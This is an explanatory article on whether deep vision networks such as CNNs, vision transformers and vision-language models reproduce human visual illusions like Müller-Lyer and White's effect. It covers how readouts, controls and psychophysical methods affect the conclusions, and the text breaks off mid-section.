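# Do deep vision networks fall for human visual illusions, and what would that show?

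## What is a visual illusion, and what would it mean for a network to have one?

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a drawing of two equally long lines that look unequal. Each line has a pair of short oblique strokes, the fins, at either end. On one line the fins fold back over the shaft and form arrowheads. On the other they spread away from it, like the feathers of an arrow:

```
<------------>
>------------<
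```

In the Müller-Lyer figure, most people judge the line with the arrowheads to be shorter than the other line, although the two are equal. Franz Carl Müller-Lyer, a German sociologist, described the figure in 1889, and psychologists have since run thousands of experiments on it (Amir and Firestone, 2025, *Is visual perception WEIRD?*). In the human data that *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in a Computational Model of Biological Object Recognition* (Zeman, Obst and colleagues, 2013) used as a benchmark, the misjudgement was about a quarter of the line's length when the fins made an angle of 20 degrees with the shaft. People still see one line as longer after measuring both with a ruler.

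Researchers now show visual illusions to artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples to label or describe images, to test whether they make the same mistakes as people. How to interpret a positive result depends on how we define an illusion and what counts as a network having one.

### Illusions, inducers and control images

A visual illusion is a systematic difference between what a picture physically contains and what an observer reports seeing in it. "Systematic" means that the error goes in the same direction each time, which excludes slips and noise. This definition follows the psychologist Richard Gregory. *The Nature of Illusions* (Tyler, 2022) quotes him as limiting the word to systematic "discrepancies from simple measurements with rulers, photometers, clocks, and so on". Gregory chose this standard because physics describes a world so unlike appearances that almost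 every perception would be an illusion if compared with it.

Tyler also requires that the observer be able to check the experience and find it aberrant, for instance by putting a straightedge on the page. This requirement suits people but would rule out most networks by definition, since a program that outputs a single label cannot check anything. Gregory's definition requires only a measurement of the stimulus and a report from the observer, so experiments can test whether a network has illusions.

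Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, would drop the word "illusion". Rogers holds that it has no coherent definition, and that most so-called illusions are either not illusory on any definition, plain consequences of how perceptual systems work, or products of artificial and impoverished displays. Tyler answers this kind of argument by saying that explaining an effect does not remove it, because the lines still look tilted to someone who knows why. The dispute matters little for experiments on networks, because researchers can measure the difference between the physical stimulus and what is reported, whatever they call it.

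The inducer is the part of the figure that causes the misjudgement, such as the fins in the Müller-Lyer figure. A control image matches the illusion figure but lacks the feature that misleads people. A drawing without fins also has fewer strokes, and a network might respond to that difference alone. Zeman and colleagues therefore kept the fins but turned them so that those at both ends of a line pointed the same way, giving every line one arrowhead and one tail. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) adds a reversed version, in which the inducers favour the opposite answer, which reveals whether a network merely tends to answer "top".

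### The figures

*Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sorts illusions into five categories, and Watanabe sorts them into six. Four groups are enough to organize the experiments on networks.

| Group | Figure | What the picture contains | What people report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and colour | Simultaneous contrast | Two identical grey squares, one on a dark ground and one on a light ground | The square on the dark ground looks lighter |
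| | White's effect | Identical grey bars that interrupt either black or white stripes | The bars in the black stripes look lighter |
| | Checker shadow | Two equally bright squares of a checkerboard, one of them inside a shadow | The square in the shadow looks lighter |
| | Munker-White | Identical discs behind stripes of different colours | The discs differ in hue |
| | Hermann grid | Black squares with white lanes between them | Grey smudges appear where the lanes cross |
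| Geometric | Müller-Lyer | Equal lines with fins in opposite directions | The line with arrowheads looks shorter |
| | Ebbinghaus | Two equal discs, one among large discs and one among small ones | The disc among small ones looks larger |
| | Delboeuf | Two equal circles, one inside a slightly larger ring | The circle in the ring looks larger |
| | Ponzo | Two equal bars between converging lines | The bar nearer the meeting point looks longer |
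| | Vertical-horizontal | An upright and a level line of equal length | The upright line looks longer |
| | Poggendorff | A slanting line that disappears behind a strip and comes out again | The two halves look out of line |
| | Zöllner | Parallel lines with short oblique strokes across them | The lines look tilted towards each other |
| | Tilt | A striped disc inside a larger disc with stripes at another slant | The inner stripes look rotated |
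| | Café wall | Offset rows of black and white tiles with grey lines between the rows | The level lines look slanted |
| Illusory edges | Kanizsa triangle | Three black discs, each missing a wedge | A triangle with visible edges covers the discs |
| | Ehrenstein | Radiating lines that stop short of a centre | A bright disc fills the gap |
| Motion | Rotating snakes | Still rings with repeating steps from dark to light | The rings turn |
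| | Fraser-Wilcox | Still sectors that shade from dark to light | The pattern drifts round |

These figures do not seem to test a single trait. In *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?*, Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues (2026) had 30 volunteers adjust 13 illusion figures, for example until two lines looked equally long. People with a strong Ebbinghaus effect did not generally have a strong Müller-Lyer effect, and correlations were high mainly between two versions of the same figure. The sample was small, but earlier studies had found the same. These findings suggest that a network's result on one figure does little to predict its result on another.

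People also differ in how strongly they experience an illusion, so there is no single human value for a network to match. Amir and Firestone recount that the anthropologist W.H.R. Rivers tested people on the Müller-Lyer figure in the Torres Strait and India at the start of the twentieth century. Murray Islanders and the Todas showed a weaker effect than English adults, while the Urális and Sholagas showed a stronger one. Rivers suspected that translation and the way people approached the task accounted for some of these differences.

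### From picture to answer

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. It computes its output from these by arithmetic with a second set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights. A program compares the network's output with the right answer for many images and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error.

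The first layer of a convolutional network (CNN) applies small filters, each a grid of weights, at every position in the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the products. The sum is high where the image contains the pattern that the filter fits, such as a dark-to-light edge at a certain slant. The sums from each filter form a map, and the next layer applies its own filters to those maps. Later layers draw on wider regions of the image and respond to more complicated patterns, until a last step converts the final maps into a score for each possible label. On a Müller-Lyer figure, a filter that covers the tip of the shaft also covers part of the fins, and the network separates the two only if training has produced weights that do so. Yang and colleagues note that the computation stays largely local, which limits how well a CNN can relate distant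 parts of a scene.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, it calculates how much weight to give every other patch when updating each patch, and blends their numbers accordingly. The two ends of a line can therefore influence each other from the first layer. A ViT needs more training images than a CNN because it lacks the CNN's built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together.

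In a vision-language model (VLM), an image network, usually a ViT, passes its numbers for the image patches to a language model. The language model takes these numbers together with the words of a question and produces its reply piece by piece, calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. As Watanabe points out, its training data include the famous illusion figures and their explanations, so its answers about those figures are hard to interpret.

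Some images cause networks to make mistakes that people don't make. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a network give a wrong answer. Someone who has the network's weights can calculate how slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would change the scores, and then shift every pixel a little in the direction that favors a wrong answer. A person may not notice any of these shifts, but their effects on the scores add up over thousands of pixels. Yang and colleagues reproduce an example in which such a change led a captioning model to describe two bears as "two sheep in a field".

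An out-of-distribution image is one that differs systematically from the images on which a network trained. A pencil sketch is out of distribution for a network trained only on photographs. Whether an image is out of distribution depends on the training set as well as the image. A Müller-Lyer figure resembles nothing in a set of animal photographs, but it is nearly ordinary for a network trained on line drawings. An adversarial image is an odder case because it looks just like the training images to a human.

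### Three claims of rising strength

A psychologist who studies illusions in people depends on their reports, but can also look at the figure and see the effect. A researcher studying a network has only numbers, which are the activity in its layers and its final output. An animal classifier has no output that means "longer", so the researcher has to add a readout, a procedure that turns the network's activity or output into an answer. A vision-language model (VLM) will reply in words when asked how a figure looks. Watanabe found that two current VLMs often gave the illusory answer to that question and almost never gave it when asked for the physical fact. This resembles the way an illusion persists in people who know the physical fact, but Watanabe grants that the models may simply have learnt how people describe such figures.

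"The network has the illusion" can mean several things. The weakest claim, *same answer*, is that the network gives the same wrong answer as people. This is easy to establish, but a network can easily give that answer for the wrong reason. When Watanabe turned the notched discs of the Kanizsa figure outward, which removes the triangle for people, the models still reported a triangle in 90 to 100% of calls. Animal studies face the same problem. In *Truth is in the eye of the beholder*, dogs at first appeared to see the Müller-Lyer illusion as people do. Further tests paired the figure with a plain line, and the dogs chose the plain line 72% of the time when the arrowheads pointed inward and 77% when they pointed outward. The arrowheads' direction determines the direction of the illusion in people, but it made little difference to the dogs, and the experimenters concluded that the dogs were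 using other features of the drawings.

*Same error pattern* is the stronger claim that the network's errors grow, shrink and change direction with the figure as human errors do. Zeman and colleagues tested this with HMAX, a relative of the CNN modelled on cells in the visual cortex, whose layers alternate between matching templates and pooling the matches. They trained it to classify the top line as longer or shorter than the bottom one, using 450 drawings with crossed fins that cause no illusion. It was right on 90.3% of control images. They then gave the top line tails and the bottom line arrowheads, and varied the angle of the fins. For each angle they found the point of subjective equality, the physical difference in length at which the model gave the two answers equally often.

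With 20-degree fins, the top line had to be 41 pixels shorter than the bottom one for HMAX to classify them as equal. For lines of that size, the human figure of 26% is about 47 pixels. The effect weakens as the fins open in both people and HMAX, but it weakened too fast in HMAX, falling to 12.5 pixels at 40 degrees and zero at 60, while people still misjudge the lines at angles of up to 80 degrees. The model errs in the same direction as people and reproduces part of their error pattern.

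The strongest claim is *same computation*, meaning that the network makes its error through the same steps that produce the human one. Outputs alone cannot establish this, so researchers have to alter the network or look inside it. *Seeing what is not there* (Salvatella, Farndale Wright and Clayton, 2026) took this approach to illusory edges, using a network that outlines shapes. The network found about 28% of the shapes in Kanizsa-type figures. A version without its top-down pathway found about 3%, although it still found about 95% of ordinary shapes. No version reported a shape in the control figures.

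That is good evidence about which part of this network matters, but weaker evidence that the network resembles the brain. Brain recordings also link illusory edges to feedback from higher visual areas, but that feedback returns to areas that have already responded, whereas the network's top-down pathway consists of layers that enlarge coarse maps in a single forward pass. Whether the two count as the same computation depends on how abstractly one describes them.

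Researchers have not settled why people see the Müller-Lyer illusion. Amir and Firestone list accounts on which people average over the whole figure, misplace the ends of the lines, lose fine detail to something like blurring, make eye movements that overshoot, or read the fins as corners in depth, and they add that several of these mechanisms may operate at once. The model HMAX makes the same error as people, but in one trained copy Zeman and colleagues found that the most influential features carried fine detail, which rules out blurring as the cause. If blurring explains the illusion in people, then HMAX makes the same error for a different reason.

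### Why study errors at all

Vision scientists value illusions because many seem to be side effects of computations that usually help. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* calls them "rational mistakes" because objects often hide parts of one another, so a visual system that fills in missing edges will usually be right, although it will also see edges in a Kanizsa triangle that aren't there.

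Kemp, Xu and Cropper (2026), in *A Bayesian Account of the Phantom Lighthouse Illusion*, work the idea out for a case in which the error can run to kilometres. A person who stands at night with their back to a lighthouse may see the beams overhead as coming from a second lighthouse, far out in front. In the model, the observer estimates the distance *d* of each point on the beam from a noisy visual estimate *d\** and the angle of elevation *θ*:

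P(*d* | *d\**, *θ*) ∝ P(*d\** | *d*, *θ*) × P(*d* | *θ*)

The last factor is the observer's expectation about distances, which Kemp and colleagues took from laser scans of 76 outdoor scenes. In daylight, the first factor on the right largely determines the estimate. In darkness, that factor carries almost no information, so the estimate depends mostly on expectation. That expectation places the far end of the beam much too near, so successive beams seem to meet ahead of the observer. The model predicted that the illusion would begin about 67 metres from a 30-metre lighthouse, and a virtual reality experiment supported the prediction. Some other modelling choices moved that distance to 54 or 120 metres.

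On this view, an illusion is the error a well-adapted system makes when it meets a scene unlike those it adapted to. A network given an out-of-distribution image is in a similar position, which makes human errors interesting to people who study networks. But a shared illusion need not come from shared experience of natural scenes. HMAX was trained only on black lines on white and still misjudged the Müller-Lyer figure.

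When a network and a person make the same error, is that evidence that they carry out the same computation? And can we use human errors to predict what a network will do with images unlike its training images? The answer to one question could be yes and the other no. A network that works quite differently from the eye and brain might still make errors in the same places often enough to be predictable, and sharing one computation with human vision doesn't rule out differences in all the others. Prediction also requires more than a match on a single figure. A forecast based on the human data could have come within about six pixels of HMAX's error at 20 degrees, but at 60 degrees it would have included an error that the model did not make.

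## How can a network be tested for an illusion?

To test a person for an illusion, a researcher shows them a picture and asks a question about it. With most networks, the researcher has to use a readout instead of a question, and the choice of readout can create an illusion or hide one. The rest of the procedure comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people's reports change with the physical stimulus.

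### The point of subjective equality

In a two-alternative forced choice, an observer gets two options and must pick one, even when neither seems right. *Artificial mental phenomena* (2019) applies the method to AI systems. To measure the Müller-Lyer illusion this way, an experimenter could pair a 100-pixel line that has tails with plain lines of various lengths, and count how often the observer picks the plain line as longer. Here are some invented results:

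| Length of the plain line (pixels) | 94 | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 112 | 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the observer picks it as longer | 2% | 16% | 31% | 50% | 69% | 84% | 98% |

The experimenter then fits an S-shaped curve to the percentages, often this one:

P(plain line picked) = Φ((*x* − *m*) / *s*)

Here *x* is the length of the plain line, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and is one half at zero. The point of subjective equality is *m*, and *s* sets how gradually the curve rises. In the table *s* is 6 and *m* is 106, so the tails add 6 pixels to the apparent length of the line.

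An observer may lean towards one answer even without an illusion. Experimenters therefore also find the point of subjective equality for a control figure and subtract it from the one for the illusion. *Quantifying the Effect of Thermal Illusions in Virtual Reality* (2025) does this in degrees of temperature, while brightness illusions are measured in grey levels. In the human measurements for *BRI3L* (2024), a set of brightness illusions for testing networks, the darker-looking target had a grey level of 150 but looked about 49 levels darker than that in White's effect and 35 levels darker in simultaneous contrast.

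Most networks give the same output for the same image every time, so repeating a trial would produce a step instead of a smooth curve. Researchers get a curve by redrawing the figure with different positions, lengths and stroke widths. The slope then reflects how much the drawings vary, not uncertainty in the human sense.

### Five readouts and how they mislead

Some networks take in a noisy or blurred photograph and output a clean one. The obvious way to test them for an illusion is to compare pixel values in the output image. If two identical grey bars go in and one comes out lighter, the researcher counts that bar as the one that looks lighter to the network. In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) trained six small CNNs to remove noise, blur or both, then tested them on five figures, including White's effect. About 80%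 of the shifts matched the direction of the human illusion.

This readout assumes that the output image is what the network perceives, as Gomez-Villa and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore ran a second test that doesn't need the assumption. In the human version, people adjust a patch on a neutral background until it looks the same as a patch in a coloured surround. For a network, a program searches for the patch colour *t′* that gives the same response on the neutral background *w* as the original patch *t* gives in its surround *s*:

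*t′* = the *t\** that minimizes | *r*(*t\**, *w*) − *r*(*t*, *s*) |

where *r* is the network's response at the patch. The answer is a colour, as it is for people, so the two are directly comparable. People's matches shift away from the colour of the surround. The matches of the six networks shifted towards it. The change of figure may account for part of this reversal, since the first test had no plain coloured surrounds. The nearest thing to one was a colour gradient, and on that figure the three shallower networks had already gone against the human direction.

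Pixel readouts also depend on how well the network repairs images. A perfect repair would leave a clean figure unchanged, and a 17-layer noise-removal network that Gomez-Villa and colleagues also tested came so close to this that its illusions almost disappeared. A poor repair may leave some blur. In White's effect, the grey bars that interrupt the black stripes have white stripes on either side, so blur alone would make the bars lighter, which is also how people see them.

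An illusion could also arise inside a network without reaching the pixels. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, looked for one in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They used pictures in which two regions of the same colour look different to people. In the middle layers of a model trained on photographs of churches, the activity for the two regions differed 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as it did for control pictures, which lacked the misleading context. But when they inserted the activity from the illusion pictures into the model as it processed the control pictures, the output pixels did not measurably change. *The Art of Deception* (2024) did find human-like shifts in the pixels of a diffusion model, after running it backwards for five steps.

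Object classifiers output labels, so researchers often compare their feature vectors instead. A feature vector is the list of activity values in one layer, and the cosine distance between two of them, *a* and *b*, is

1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which is zero when the vectors point in the same direction. Ward (2019), in *Exploring Perceptual Illusions in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this distance into a forced choice. VGG19, a CNN trained to name objects, processed a Müller-Lyer figure and two test lines, one of which had the true length. The line whose vector lay closer to that of the figure counted as the network's choice. By this measure VGG19 put the line with arrowheads 37% below its true length and the line with tails 5% below. People doing a similar task put them 16% below and 22% above.

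The distance reflects everything in the picture, and VGG19 can't be told to attend only to the shaft. Ward suspects that this distorted the Ebbinghaus test, where the whole display was always larger than the central disc. The network overestimated that disc by 49% among large discs and by 59% among small ones. Ward argues that overall size can't explain the Müller-Lyer result, because it would have made both estimates too high. This argument rules out overall size as the only cause, but overall size could still have made a smaller contribution on top of some other bias, since the wider figure did get the higher estimate.

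A decoder can estimate one property, such as line length, from a network's activity. The researcher freezes the network, gives it figures that don't cause an illusion, and fits weights that turn the activity in one layer into an estimate of length. The researcher then gives the network the illusion figure and uses the same weights to estimate length. Because the weights are fitted only for accuracy on the training figures, the decoder may rely on any feature that correlates with length in them. Its estimates can also be badly wrong for a figure unlike them. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *MindSet*, got some estimates ten times the true size. The result can also depend on the layer. Jang and Sinha (2025), in *Do deep neural networks perceive contextual visual illusions?*, found illusion-like effects with decoders in deep layers, although the activity at the target's location followed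 its physical size. If a researcher tests dozens of layers and reports only the largest effect, that effect will sometimes be due to chance.

For motion illusions, researchers use networks that predict the next frames of a video. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) gave one such network, PredNet, a still picture of the rotating snakes illusion 20 times in a row and let it predict what came next. They used a standard program to compute the optical flow between the first two predicted frames, then calculated the average speed of rotation about the centre of the ring. They had first tested the method on videos of a real propeller, and the propeller in the predicted frames turned the right way whether the real one spun clockwise or anticlockwise.

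Other movements can distort an average speed of rotation. If the whole picture slides to the right, the top of the ring moves clockwise about the centre and the bottom moves anticlockwise, so the two cancel. But if the top slides further than the bottom, the average shows a rotation that isn't there. Watanabe and colleagues think something like this happened after 100,000 to 300,000 training images, when much of the predicted picture drifted in one direction by uneven amounts. A map of the flow, with an arrow at each point, would distinguish this drift from rotation.

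A vision-language model (VLM) can be tested by asking it a question about the illusion, but the wording can affect its reply. Watanabe notes that a question beginning "Even so" encourages the model to name one of the lines. The model may also have learnt the answer along with the famous figure.

### An illusion made from total extent

Several of these readouts could pick up the overall width of a figure along with the length of the line. Here is an invented example of what that would do. Suppose that a readout amounts to

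0.8 × line length + 0.2 × total extent

where total extent is the distance from the leftmost point of the figure to the rightmost. A 100-pixel line has tails that stretch the whole figure to 130 pixels, so the readout returns 80 + 26 = 106. With arrowheads, the fins lie over the shaft and the extent stays at 100, so it returns 100. The line with tails comes out longer, as it does for people, and it would take a plain line of 106 pixels to match it. This is the same point of subjective equality as in the table above, but the readout has only added some of the width of the fins to a correct measure of the line.

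A network could easily end up with a readout like this, because longer lines usually make wider figures. Zeman and colleagues tried to prevent it in HMAX by varying the length and angle of the crossed fins in their training drawings. This makes total extent a less reliable guide to line length, but longer lines still make wider figures on average.

A plain 100-pixel line is a more useful control for exposing the weighting than the image Zeman and colleagues used for testing, which has an arrowhead and a tail on each line. The readout gives the plain line a length of 100, the same as the line with arrowheads, whereas people usually see the line with arrowheads as shorter. Zeman and colleagues' control would not expose the weighting because, with fins of the size above, both figures would be 115 pixels wide and the readout would give 103 for both lines.

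A better control changes the extent without changing what people see. *Complex cells decrease errors for the Müller-Lyer illusion* reports that crossed fins cause no illusion of length in people, so they should work here. For example, crossed fins can reach 5 pixels past each end of one 100-pixel line and 15 pixels past each end of another, with the same number of strokes. The readout returns 102 for the first line and 106 for the second, while a person should see them as equal.

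*Truth is in the eye of the beholder* ran into this problem with dogs, which at first made the human choice 64% of the time. The study then matched the figures for total extent by giving the one with tails a shorter shaft, and the dogs chose each figure about half the time. This is consistent with the dogs going by overall size, but an illusion just strong enough to cancel the difference between the shafts would have produced the same result. Crossed fins would have avoided the ambiguity.

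### Checks on an illusion experiment

Readers can judge later experiments by six checks: matched controls, reversed inducers, real physical differences, graded strength, several trained copies of the network, and human data on the same images.

Matched controls rule out responses to features that merely accompany the inducers. Each control works only for the features it matches, as the example of total extent shows, so one is rarely enough. Ranka and Chopra used several, including removing the context and shuffling the pixels inside one of the two target regions, which keeps the region's colours but destroys their arrangement. After the shuffling, the effect collapsed in the middle layers but survived in a layer just before them, which suggests that this earlier layer was responding to local colour and contrast and not to the figure as a whole.

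Reversing the inducers in half the figures rules out a fixed preference for one position, because a model that always answers "top" then drops to 50%. Zeman and colleagues always put the tails on top, but they could still rule out a general preference for "longer" because HMAX was about equally accurate on long and short control images. Reversal can't rule out a response to total extent, because the line with tails has the greater total extent in either position.

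Testing a network on real physical differences shows whether the network and readout can measure the property. If they can't, a failure to find the illusion means little. The dogs could not tell apart bars that differed by less than 1.5 centimetres, so they might have missed a small illusion. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tests VLMs by varying the real difference between the lines separately from the angle of the arrowheads, so a model that answers "equal" to every famous figure will be wrong when the lines are unequal.

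In a graded-strength test, the experimenter varies the inducer and checks whether the network's error changes as it does in people. A network is less likely to pass this test by accident than a test with a single figure, but it still can. In the invented example, opening the fins makes the figure narrower, so the false illusion shrinks as the fin angle grows, just as the human one does. The exact rate at which the error shrinks can help distinguish between explanations. If total extent alone had caused HMAX's error, the error should have shrunk with the cosine of the angle, losing about a fifth of its size between 20 and 40 degrees and nearly half by 60. It shrank much faster and was gone by 60 degrees, which counts against total extent as the whole explanation.

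The direction of the change also matters. Ranka and Chopra found that untrained networks, with random weights, responded to illusion strength almost as regularly as trained ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. But the response rose in some copies and fell in others. Any steady change in a drawing is likely to cause a steady change in activity, so a high correlation without a consistent direction is not evidence of an illusion.

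Training starts from random weights, and a single network may show an illusion only because of its particular starting weights. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a small CNN that differed only in their starting weights. All ten classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of images correctly. For each copy, they measured how much the activity differed between every pair of 1,000 test images. The copies largely agreed in the first layer, but in the last convolutional layer one copy's differences accounted for only 44% of the variation in another's. Readouts that compare feature vectors often use late layers, so their results are especially likely to depend on the starting weights. Mehrer and colleagues recommend drawing conclusions from groups of networks. Illusion results can also vary between copies. When Kirubeswaran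 and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, retrained PredNet ten times, only four copies predicted motion in the direction humans see in the rotating snakes illusion.

Finally, people should see the same images as the network. A textbook illusion may be weak or absent in the version the network receives. Ward's participants overestimated the upright line in the vertical-horizontal figure by only 1%, less than is usual for this illusion. VGG19 showed no illusion for that figure, and without the human data this would have looked like a difference between the network and people. Viewing conditions also matter. Zeman and colleagues point out that HMAX has no feedback connections, so the fairest comparison would be with people who see each figure briefly before another image interrupts their processing.

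Human data would also help to detect the invented readout. It could pass the tests with reversed inducers, real differences and fin angles, but it outputs the true length of the line with arrowheads, whereas Ward's participants saw that line as 16% shorter than it was.

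## Do networks misjudge brightness and colour as people do?

Many networks trained on photographs shift the brightness or colour of identical targets in the direction that people report. How much this means depends on the figure, because for some figures very simple arithmetic produces the same shift.

### What simple arithmetic can do

Take simultaneous contrast, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A grey target of 0.5 appears once on a dark surround of 0.2 and once on a light surround of 0.8. Suppose that a program subtracts a fifth of the surround from the target:

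0.5 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.46 on the dark surround

0.5 − (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.34 on the light surround

The target on the dark surround comes out lighter, as it does for people. If the program instead mixes in a tenth of the surround, as a slight blur would, the order reverses:

(0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.47 on the dark surround

(0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.53 on the light surround

Any process that lets neighbouring pixels affect each other is likely to shift a patch's brightness either away from that of its surroundings or towards it. A network can therefore match people on simultaneous contrast while having very little in common with them. In *Relative Brightness in Natural Images*, an untrained filter that removes image content coarser than the object of interest accounts for the relative brightness of patches placed in natural scenes and for many brightness illusions. Removing coarse content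 is close to subtracting the local average.

White's effect is a stronger test because subtraction gives the wrong answer. When the grey bars are taller than they are wide, a bar that interrupts a black stripe has mostly white next to it, so contrast should make it look darker, yet people see it as lighter. *An exponential filter model predicts lightness illusions* describes this as assimilation, a shift towards the brightness of the bordering areas. Suppose that three quarters of each bar's border touches the stripes on either side. The average surround is then 0.75 for the bar in the black stripe and 0.25 for the bar in the white stripe, and the two rules give these results:

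| | Contrast: dark surround | Contrast: light surround | White's: bar in black stripe | White's: bar in white stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a fifth of the surround | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Mix in a tenth of the surround | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| What people see | Lighter | Darker | Lighter | Darker |

Each rule gets only one of the two figures right. A network could match people's judgements of White's effect just by blurring the image, so the informative result would be a match on both figures with the same weights and readout. Even that would not show that the network works like human vision, because ODOG, a classical vision-science model that combines filters of several sizes and orientations, accounts for both effects without learning anything from photographs.

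### The first networks

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can Be Deceived by Visual Illusions* (2019), Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues tested three very small CNNs, each with a single hidden layer of eight filters. One had learned to remove noise from photographs and another to remove blur. The third had learned colour constancy, which here means removing the tint that coloured lighting gives a scene.

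The networks were tested on five figures, including White's effect. In the Dungeon and Hong-Shevell figures, grey squares or rings look closer in brightness to the shapes around them than they really are. In the gradient figure, identical discs lie on a background that runs from dark to light, and they look lighter where the background is darker. The Chevreul figure is a row of uniform grey bands that look uneven near their borders.

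On the grey versions, the noise-removal network shifted in the same direction as people on every figure but Chevreul. The deblurring network did so on every figure but Dungeon, where it shifted the opposite way. The colour-constancy network also shifted the opposite way on Dungeon, and it did not match people on Chevreul. All three matched people on White's effect, although the noise-removal network's shift was weak. On the coloured versions, the noise-removal network did not match people on the gradient, and the deblurring network did not match them on Hong-Shevell.

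Gomez-Villa and colleagues also tried two standard image-processing programs. A noise remover reproduced the Hong-Shevell illusion but not the gradient illusion, and a contrast enhancer did the opposite, much like the two rules above. The noise-removal and deblurring networks reproduced both illusions, at least in the grey versions, so they did more than either program.

But small changes could undo this. In the noise-removal network, the grey Dungeon effect disappeared when the squares grew from 4 to 8 pixels. With filters 15 pixels wide, shrinking the squares from 4 pixels to 3 turned assimilation into contrast. In a deeper network, adding layers that pool neighbouring values reversed the effect, and adding shortcuts between layers mostly removed it.

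In the follow-up study by Gomez-Villa and colleagues, which found about 80% agreement with people overall, the six small networks went in the human direction in 26 of 30 cases on the grey figures:

| Grey figure | Three shallow networks (2 hidden layers) | Deeper noise removal (4 hidden layers) | Deeper deblurring (4 hidden layers) | Deeper network for both (4 hidden layers) | 17-layer noise removal |
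|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon | All three | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but tiny |
| Hong-Shevell | All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| White's effect | All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradient | All three | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but tiny |
| Chevreul | Two | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A count like this treats each figure as a separate test. In *Relationships among lightness illusions uncovered by analyses of individual differences*, Kobayashi and Shapiro (2025) object to grading models this way. They measured many brightness illusions in people and found common factors behind them, so a model's successes on related figures may amount to one success counted several times.

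All of these networks output pictures, but Sun and Dekel (2021), in *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid*, tested two object classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-101. In the scintillating grid, grey bars cross on a black background with a white disc at each crossing, and people see black smudges flicker inside the discs. Sun and Dekel darkened the discs in 20 steps from white to black and measured at each step how much the activity in a late layer differed from its activity for white discs.

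In VGG-19, the activity produced by a picture with white discs was closer to that produced by one with black discs than by one with grey discs. Sun and Dekel take this as a counterpart of people seeing black inside white. As the discs darkened, the distance from the white-disc picture peaked at a luminance of 0.45 and then fell, whereas black discs would have been furthest if activity simply followed the pixels. In controls with no bars, or with bars shifted off the discs, the distance rose steadily on average. Wavy bars and larger discs, which weaken the illusion in people, gave a smaller reversal in the network.

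The peak may also have arisen because discs with a luminance of 0.45 nearly matched the bars, at 0.5, and could partly vanish into the grid. Sun and Dekel gave each disc a thin light rim to preserve its shape. Shifting the bars off the discs removes both the illusion and this blending, so this control can't separate the two. The wavy bars are more useful because they still run through the discs, and the weaker reversal there suggests that blending is not the whole cause. Sun and Dekel were the only people who provided human ratings.

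### Fitting natural images

Gomez-Villa and colleagues explain the shifts in their small networks as a by-product of fitting the statistics of natural images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so most of the variation is coarse and relatively little is fine detail. Random noise is spread evenly over coarse and fine. The best linear filter for removing it, the Wiener filter, multiplies each spatial frequency *f* (how finely a pattern repeats) by

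*H*(*f*) = *S*(*f*) / (*S*(*f*) + *N*(*f*))

where *S* is the strength of the photographs at that frequency and *N* is the strength of the noise. If the photographs are nine times as strong as the noise in coarse patterns, the filter keeps 90% of them. If they are a quarter as strong in fine patterns, it keeps 20%.

Weakening fine patterns amounts to averaging each pixel with its neighbours. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are mostly similar, so this does little harm. In an illusion figure, a grey target may lie next to black or white, and averaging shifts its shade towards that of its surround, as in the second rule above. A network that removes blur has to strengthen fine patterns instead, which is closer to the first rule. A network trained for both tasks has to balance weakening fine patterns against strengthening them.

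To check whether the small networks worked like this, Gomez-Villa and colleagues replaced each with the linear filter that best approximated it. The filters accounted for about 94% of the shallow networks' response. The filters divided colour into a light-dark channel, a pink-green one and a yellow-blue one, much as human colour vision does, although the networks were not trained to do this.

They then compared the filters with human contrast sensitivity, which describes how faint a striped pattern can be before people stop seeing it. People are most sensitive to medium-width stripes when the pattern is light and dark, and to wide stripes when it is coloured. Similarly, the networks' filters covered a wider range of frequencies in the light-dark channel than in the colour channels. The filters matched human sensitivity only in general shape, and the match depended on the task. The noise-removal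 filters favoured coarse patterns, the deblurring filters boosted fine ones, and the filters for both tasks combined the two.

The same analysis explains why the small networks, unlike people, shifted patches towards the surround in the colour-matching test. Because the colour channels kept mainly coarse patterns, the colour of a plain surround spread into the patch. Fitting the networks to natural images produced an illusion, but not the one people see. We therefore can't predict the direction of an error from the statistics of photographs unless we also know what the network was trained to do with them.

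The illusions almost disappeared in the 17-layer network, which left only 2% of the clean image unrecovered, compared with 10 or 11% for the smaller networks. Gomez-Villa and colleagues suggest that it is too specialised in removing noise, which the test figures don't contain. On their account, illusions depend on limited capacity as well as on natural images.

### Networks that estimate surfaces

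Another version of the account starts from an ambiguity in light itself. The light that reaches the eye from a surface is

luminance = reflectance × illumination

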